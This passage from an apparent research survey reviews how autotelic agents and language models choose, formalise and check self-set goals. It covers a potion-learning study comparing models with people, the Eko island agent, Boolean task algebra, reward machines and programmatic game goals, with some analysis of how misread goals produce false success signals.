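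The model's tasks were mostly unlike the ones people invented. Of the model's tasks, 74% were mental or artistic, such as making music or writing. Only 5% involved relaxation or household activities, compared with 32% of people's tasks. When another person was included, 58% of the tasks people invented were for more than one player, such as a pillow fight. The model produced far fewer multiplayer tasks.

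Yet 75 raters who didn't know who had written the tasks found the model's more fun and more novel than people's. A goal can therefore appeal to people even if they wouldn't set it themselves. But nobody had to carry out the tasks, and what people do to pass the time in an imaginary room may differ from what they would want a robot to do in a real room.

Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, had people and models act on the goals they chose. They played an alchemy game with six potions, each with a secret recipe of two or four ingredients in a fixed order. Some recipes help with others. After a short practice, the player makes 144 attempts, each time freely choosing a potion and then its ingredients. The game shows whether the flask has filled. The player is then tested on every potion but isn't told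 about the test beforehand, so nothing outside the game rewards learning all six recipes.

The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs of each of five models. One of these, Centaur, had extra training on psychology experiments so that it would behave like a human participant. Variety in the table is the entropy of a player's choices:

H = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of attempts spent on potion i. H is 0 for a player who always tries the same potion and 1.79 for one who tries all six equally often. All figures are averages.

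| Player | Chose the same potion again | Variety | Success when choosing freely | Success on the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 54% | 1.67 | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 1.51 | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 0.12 | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 93% | 0.12 | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 94% | 0.20 | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 35% | 1.41 | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 typically found one recipe and kept making that potion. This lowered its test score, because a player who knows only one of the six recipes scores 17%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was just as repetitive but usually stuck with a potion it couldn't make, always the first on the list. Gemini 2.5 Pro explored much as people do and learned nearly everything, but its runs resembled each other more than people's did.

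GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning in the main experiment, but that does not seem to explain its result. When the researchers had it reason step by step, its success at the potions it chose rose to 99%, but it repeated itself even more and scored only 32% on the test. Telling models to act like a student in a psychology study made little difference. GPT-5.4, which played on the same kind of web page as the human participants, chose the same potion again 84% of the time.

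All these models are old by December 2026, and they differed so much from each other that the results are a poor guide to what newer ones would do. The study shows that a model can interpret a goal correctly and still be bad at choosing what to practise. GPT-5 correctly interpreted the goal of making a potion, and its successes were real. If it set goals for an autotelic agent, the agent would have a very high success rate but learn almost nothing. A rule like MAGELLAN's, which favours goals on which the agent is making progress, would help.

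Molinaro and colleagues add that copying people isn't always desirable. In a second task, people kept working towards a goal long after they would have done better to switch, and a model that did the same would be copying a mistake.

### Agents that set their own tasks for hours

Newer agents can propose tasks for themselves over long periods. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) mention Voyager, which explores Minecraft using a language model to suggest what to try next, and a 2025 agent that has a separate stage for proposing tasks and keeps its memory in files. Their own agent, Eko, is an ordinary coding assistant connected to a body on a simulated island with twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. It has no separate stage for proposing tasks. It receives the message "Begin" and a description of itself as curious and easily bored, but no task.

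Thirteen copies of the agent, all using Claude Opus 4.7, spent 30 hours each on the island. They built towers, spelled words in cubes, climbed hills and invented sports. One put the ring on a ledge as a basketball hoop and threw cubes at it. Their goals were much more varied than GPT-5's potion goals. But the island offered more to do and their instructions encouraged variety, so the comparison doesn't show that the newer model is better at choosing goals.

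Eko has to decide whether it has met the goals it sets. One copy recorded a juggling marathon of 50 catches. When it later checked the timing, it found that it had picked the cube up again each time before the cube could fly. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules. IMAGINE can judge success only with its classifier, but Eko could draw on what people mean by catching something. The researchers chose this single episode because it was striking, so it doesn't show how often such errors go unnoticed.

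The copies' time on the island helped them later. When Cloos and colleagues gave them specific goals, 8 of the 13 built more than two five-block towers in an hour, compared with only 2 of 13 newcomers. The language model itself hadn't changed, so the difference came from the notes each copy had written for itself.

Some of those notes were wrong. One copy had written that it couldn't reliably stack blocks by placing them and should throw them into position instead. Placing does work, and the copy built significantly taller towers after the researchers deleted every mention of this belief. It already understood what a tower was, but while it relied on its notes, it had little reason to try placing blocks and find out that the notes were wrong.

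## Formal rules and filters that constrain what a new goal means

The agents described so far compose goals in ordinary words and then have to work out what each new sentence requires. A designer can avoid some of that guesswork by having the agent use a formal language, which has fixed rules for combining its parts. Agents that use ordinary sentences can instead discard doubtful ones or ask a person about them.

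### Goals as sets of end states

The simplest formal goal is a list of acceptable end states. *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) defines AND, OR and NOT for such goals. It assumes that all tasks share the same world and differ only in which end states they reward, and that each end state is either wanted or unwanted.

Take a building with four rooms, where stopping in a wanted room earns 2 and stopping in any other earns −0.1. If r is the reward, the rules are:

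A and B: min(r_A, r_B)

A or B: max(r_A, r_B)

not A: (2 − 0.1) − r_A

| Room | Top | Left | Top and left | Not left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.1 |
| Top right | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 |
| Bottom left | −0.1 | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Bottom right | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 2 |

Some earlier researchers approximated "and" by averaging the two rewards. That would give the bottom-left room a reward of 0.95 for "top and left", although it isn't at the top.

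The agent can also act on a composed goal without practising it, but only if it has learned more than usual about the basic goals. Suppose it starts in the bottom right room. An ordinary value function for "top" covers only the nearest top room, the top right, and one for "left" covers only the bottom left. Neither covers the top left, the only room that satisfies both goals. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore had their agents learn a separate value for heading to each end state, including unwanted ones. The researchers proved that combining these values by the same rules gives the best possible behaviour for the new goal, provided that actions have predictable results. Learning two tasks is enough to perform 16 composed ones. In a simple video game, an agent that had learned to collect blue objects and to collect squares could collect blue squares with no further training.

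Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, simplified the method. Their agent does the logic on the lists of wanted states and needs only two learned value functions, one for when every end state is wanted and one for when none is. They also proved that when actions have random results, there are worlds in which every possible list of wanted states calls for a different best action, so no small set of learned values is enough. In a 16-room building, both versions fell further below the best possible score as moves became less reliable, and the original fell faster. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof suspect that errors in the learned values pass from one operation to the next, and that NOT is the worst because it combines three learned values.

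These proofs cover how the agent behaves once someone has listed the wanted states. If the list for "left" includes the wrong room, the agent will take the best route there.

The algebra also treats every property as an intersective adjective like "carnivorous". "Blue square" works because "blue" refers to the same set of things whether it describes squares or anything else. But intersecting the set of clean things with the set of fish doesn't give the gutted fish that a cook wants. A designer would have to add "gutted" as a separate basic property and know in advance that "clean" requires it when applied to fish.

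### Learning the basic properties from data

In the Boolean task algebra, the environment tells the agent when it has achieved each basic goal. Li, Klassen and colleagues (2025), in *Ground-Compose-Reinforce*, built an agent that learns to recognize the basic properties and then judges its own success at new goals. It works in three stages:

1. **Ground.** A classifier learns from recordings in which every moment has labels such as "red" and "triangle".
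2. **Compose.** A person writes the goal as a reward machine. This is a kind of flowchart that moves to its next stage when a formula such as "red and triangle" becomes true, and pays out rewards along the way.
3. **Reinforce.** The agent practises. It uses its own classifier to decide which properties hold, and from these it works out which stage it has reached and what reward it has earned.

In the third stage, as in IMAGINE, nobody tells the agent whether it has succeeded. But the agent interprets the new goal by fixed rules, while IMAGINE relies on what its network has learned about combining words. The rules also cover the order of events, so the agent can't confuse having held something earlier with holding it now, as some models did with "was grasp".

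Li and colleagues tested the agent in GeoGrid, a grid with six coloured circles and triangles, and in DrawerWorld, where a simulated gripper handles three boxes and two drawers. For comparison, they trained another reward model on the same recordings to predict the rewards for whole tasks directly. They scored both agents using the true labels, which neither agent could see while practising:

| Task | Best score in the recordings | Ground-Compose-Reinforce | Whole-task reward model |
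|---|---|---|---|
| Visit a red, a green and a blue triangle in order | 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Visit all six objects, in order of colour | 1 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Visit an object of each colour in order, avoiding triangles | 1 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Hold up the red box as long as possible | 736 | 1538 | 0 |
| Find the green box and lift it | 1 | 0.61 | 0 |

In DrawerWorld, the whole-task model gave its agent high rewards while the true score stayed near zero, so the agent was learning from incorrect rewards. The agent with separate properties also learned to pick up all three boxes in turn, although no recording showed more than brief contact with a second box.

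The recordings rarely contained successes, so the whole-task model had very few to learn from. The comparison is still a reasonable guide to how the two approaches would handle an imagined goal, because an imagined goal has no recorded successes at all.

A program labelled the half a million moments in GeoGrid's 5,000 recordings of 100 steps each. To label them all by hand at one moment per second, a person would need about 139 hours.

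Someone also has to turn an English request into a reward machine. Li and colleagues had two language models translate descriptions of the four GeoGrid tasks, five times each. OpenAI's o3 got all 20 right. GPT-4o got three tasks right every time but always made a mistake on the fourth, usually a small one. But the descriptions were very explicit. One specified that the agent could visit circles and triangles of the same colour in either order, and that it would get no reward if it broke the colour order. Everyday instructions leave out most of this detail, so the test doesn't show whether a model would fill in the gaps as the speaker intended.

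### How one misread property spreads

An error in a basic property can affect any goal that uses it, and its effect depends on how the goal uses it. Suppose the classifier fails to recognize blue triangles as triangles. When the agent reaches one, it judges three goals as follows:

| Goal | Correct answer | Agent's answer |
|---|---|---|
| blue AND triangle | Yes | No |
| blue AND NOT triangle | No | Yes |
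| blue OR triangle | Yes | Yes |

In the first row, the agent misses a real success, which mostly slows its learning. In the second row, the same error produces a false positive, which tends to do more damage. For example, an agent told to avoid triangles would walk onto the blue ones and record that it had obeyed.

Goals that exclude something make it harder to build a cautious judge. Raising the threshold for "triangle" reduces false positives for goals that require triangles, but increases them for goals that exclude triangles. A designer could use two thresholds, for example counting something as a triangle only above a probability of 0.8 and as not a triangle only below 0.2. Between those values, the agent would get no reward for either kind of goal.

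A single mistake can affect billions of possible goals. Five yes-or-no properties can occur in 32 combinations, so a goal could impose any of 2³², or about 4.3 billion, logically different conditions. If the agent mistakes one combination for another, it will judge exactly half of those conditions incorrectly in that scene. Retraining the classifier on blue triangles would correct all of these errors together. With IMAGINE's reward function, a correction to one sentence might not carry over to others.

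Errors can also build up in goals with several stages. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, describes a mining robot that has to dig up gold and take it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from iron pyrite, and it gives one cell of pyrite a 60% chance of being gold. If it counts anything above 50% as gold, a single dig there moves its reward machine to the "has gold" stage. The robot then takes the pyrite to the depot and records a success.

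Keeping track of the probability seems safer, but a simple way of doing this makes matters worse. If the robot digs in that cell n times and treats each dig as independent evidence, it calculates the chance that it has gold as

1 − 0.4ⁿ

This is 84% after two digs and 99% after five, although the robot has learned nothing new about the cell. To fix this, Li and colleagues train a model that estimates the current stage from everything the robot has observed so far.

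In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), Parac, Nodari and colleagues went further and had an agent learn the reward machine itself from unreliable detectors. The agent performed about as well as agents with handwritten machines. But both methods use true signals of reward or success during training, which an imagined goal doesn't have.

### Goals written as programs

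The goals in these experiments are simpler than those people invent. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *Goals as reward-producing programs*, asked people to explore a simulation of a child's bedroom and make up a single-player game with a scoring system. They collected 98 usable games and translated each by hand into a small programming language. Each program specifies how to play and how to score, and sometimes how to set up the room and when the game ends. The program for a game of throwing balls into a bin checks that the player held a ball, that the ball then moved without being held, and that it came to rest in the bin. Running the program on a recording of play produces a score.

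People reused parts heavily across their games. Davidson and colleagues counted 126 different structures, ignoring which objects were involved, and the five most common made up 47.5% of all uses. Players also showed physical common sense. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls. IMAGINE's word swaps would combine "stack" with "ball" as readily as with "block".

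The researchers then built a program that generates new games. It first learned a scoring function that ranks human games above corrupted copies (1,024 per game), each made by replacing a random part of the game's code. The generator starts with random games, repeatedly alters them or swaps parts between two of them, and keeps the best-scoring game of each of 2,000 types.

Part of the score depends on whether any player in 382 recordings of people in the room ever brought about the conditions the game requires. When the researchers removed this part, the generated games became much worse. IMAGINE has no such check when it composes "grow red lamp". Such a check has a drawback for an agent meant to explore, because it also counts against things that are possible but untried.

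100 people each rated nine games on seven five-point scales, without knowing where the games came from. A third were human games. Another third were "matched" games, which were generated but of the same types as those human games. The rest were "unmatched" games, which were generated and of types that no participant had invented. The table gives the main differences in ratings, on the scale of the researchers' statistical model. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

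| Rating | Human minus matched | Human minus unmatched |
|---|---|---|
| Understandable | 0.00 | 1.04* |
| Fun to play | 0.14 | 1.02* |
| Fun to watch | 0.14 | 0.89* |
| Creative | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| Human-like | 0.20 | 1.40* |

Davidson and colleagues conclude that people couldn't distinguish matched games from human ones, but the data are less precise than that suggests. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in human-likeness runs from about −0.3 to 0.7, so the real gap could be half as large as the gap for unmatched games. Raters also didn't agree with each other very well. Still, the matched games clearly did better than the unmatched ones, even though the researchers had excluded the ten lowest-scoring unmatched games. Recombination worked best when the results were close to games people had already invented, which is a problem for an agent that recombines goals to get further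 from existing ones.

The ratings also don't show that people interpreted the games correctly, because the question about understanding measured only how confident raters were that they understood the game. Raters read plain-English descriptions written by GPT-4, not the programs. They also explained each game in their own words, and comparing those explanations with the programs would be a better test.

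No agent trained on these games, but their programs would have an advantage if one did, because a person could read them first. In one unmatched game, the player is supposed to throw golf balls so that they stop in a bin, but loses four points for each ball that does. A reader can spot this contradiction in seconds. If a learned reward function like IMAGINE's contained the same contradiction, someone would probably discover it only by watching the agent act.

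People who read a program can also see what it leaves out. A program for "clear the table" might require only that no object is on the table. The owner could see that it doesn't specify where the plates should go, and add that they belong in the kitchen. But she has to notice the omission, and she can't list everything that a guest or a housemate would take for granted.

The program's basic terms still need reliable detectors. The most common structure in the human games describes an object that is moving while the player is not holding it. A robot whose camera failed to detect its own grip could carry a ball across the room and get credit for throwing it. Davidson and colleagues tried to make their detectors miss events rather than report false ones. This is sensible for most conditions, but if a condition contains "not", a missed event can make it count as met when it isn't.

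Some goals may be impossible to write as programs, such as "I want to do well in school", an example Davidson and colleagues mention. They also left out games that were unclear or required too much interpretation, so their success in translating the others is little evidence that vaguer requests can be translated.

### Discarding goals on which reward functions disagree

IMAGINE's designers suggested, but did not test, a filter that discards any imagined goal on which several reward functions disagree. It could be applied to goals written as ordinary sentences, but it would catch fewer misreadings if the functions often made the same mistakes.

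Suppose five reward functions each misread a fifth of IMAGINE's 136 imagined goals. If their mistakes were independent, the chance of all five misreading a given goal would be 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%, and the filter would catch almost all of them. But if half of each function's mistakes came from the descriptions and half from its random starting weights, all five would misread the same tenth of the goals, and about 14 misread goals would pass the filter.

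Descriptions can cause such shared mistakes when they cover only one use of a word. If they use "clear" only for sweeping leaves off a path, every copy of the robot's reward function will probably count a table as cleared when its plates are on the floor. Li and colleagues' mining robot makes a related error when it treats five answers from one model as independent evidence.

Training each copy on descriptions from a different household would make the filter more useful, since some households would have cleared shelves or desks. This training wouldn't remove mistakes that come from habits most speakers share, such as not mentioning that bananas are yellow.

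The agent also needs suitable scenes for comparing the functions. Most goals are unfulfilled in most scenes, so the functions will usually all return "no", whatever they have learned. Only scenes that at least one function accepts are informative, and the agent may not have any before it practises. A robot that has never tried to clear a table has no memory of plates on the floor, so it would need to repeat the comparison as it practised.

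Discarding goals may hurt an agent's performance, though perhaps only slightly. IMAGINE's agents did almost as well with a random half of their imagined goals as with all of them. But a filter based on disagreement doesn't discard goals at random. If the functions disagreed mostly about growing plants, the filter could remove the goals from which the agent had the most to gain.

### Predicting progress on goals the agent hasn't tried

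MAGELLAN steers an agent towards goals it is making progress on, and can also estimate the chance of success at new goals. A language model processes the goal, and a small network converts the model's internal representation into the estimate. Both learn from the results of recent episodes, and success at one goal also raises the estimate for similar ones.

Gaven and colleagues tested MAGELLAN's estimates of the agent's success rate on goals the agent had never practised. Averaged over training, the estimates differed from the real rate by 0.11. A method that kept a separate record for each goal was off by 0.53, mainly because it predicted zero for any goal without a record. Another method was off by 0.09, but the experimenters had sorted the goals into groups for it. MAGELLAN's estimates were nearly perfect for grasping and worst for growing carnivores, where the error was 0.30.

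By the end of training, MAGELLAN represented most impossible goals separately from achievable ones, but it placed a few of the carnivore goals among the impossible ones, probably because the agent hadn't fully learned to achieve them. An agent that permanently discarded goals on this basis would lose some it could have learned later. MAGELLAN avoids this by continuing to choose some goals at random.

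Such predictions help identify feasible goals, but they don't show whether the agent has read a goal correctly. An agent that judges its own success could progress faster on a wrong reading than on the correct one, because the wrong one may be easier to satisfy. A robot can learn to push plates off a table sooner than it can learn to carry them to the kitchen, so a rule that favours progress would favour pushing them off.

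### Asking a person about a new goal

An agent could also ask a person what a new goal means before training on it. At 20 seconds per answer, one person could answer a question about each of IMAGINE's 136 imagined goals in about 45 minutes, but the roughly 9,000 descriptions that LMA3 collected would take 50 hours. One answer per goal may not be enough, given how much Davidson and colleagues' raters disagreed. Their study collected about ten ratings per game, and ten answers for each of LMA3's descriptions would take 500 hours.

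What the robot asks matters as much as how many answers it gets. If it asked its owner whether "clear the table" makes sense, or whether she would like it done, she would say yes to both, and neither answer would reveal that the robot's reward function also accepts broken plates on the floor. To find that out, the robot has to show her situations that its reward function accepts and ask whether each one counts as a cleared table.

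Before training, the robot may not have any such situations to show. It could ask again when it first records a success, preferably in simulation. One check might not be enough, because the robot could later find a faster method that the owner would reject.

A formal language leaves fewer questions about how words combine. In GeoGrid, a person could check how the agent recognizes five properties rather than billions of possible conditions. With ordinary sentences, the agent could ask about the goals on which its reward functions disagree, plus a random sample of the others to look for mistakes the functions share. If the agent misread 5% of those others, a sample of 60 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one misread goal.

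A model that predicts people's answers could further reduce how often an agent needs to ask them, but it might discourage exploration. Davidson and colleagues found that people tended to rate games that scored higher on their learned function as more understandable, more fun to play and more human-like, but less creative. An agent that used such a score to choose which goals to practise without asking would mostly practise familiar ones.
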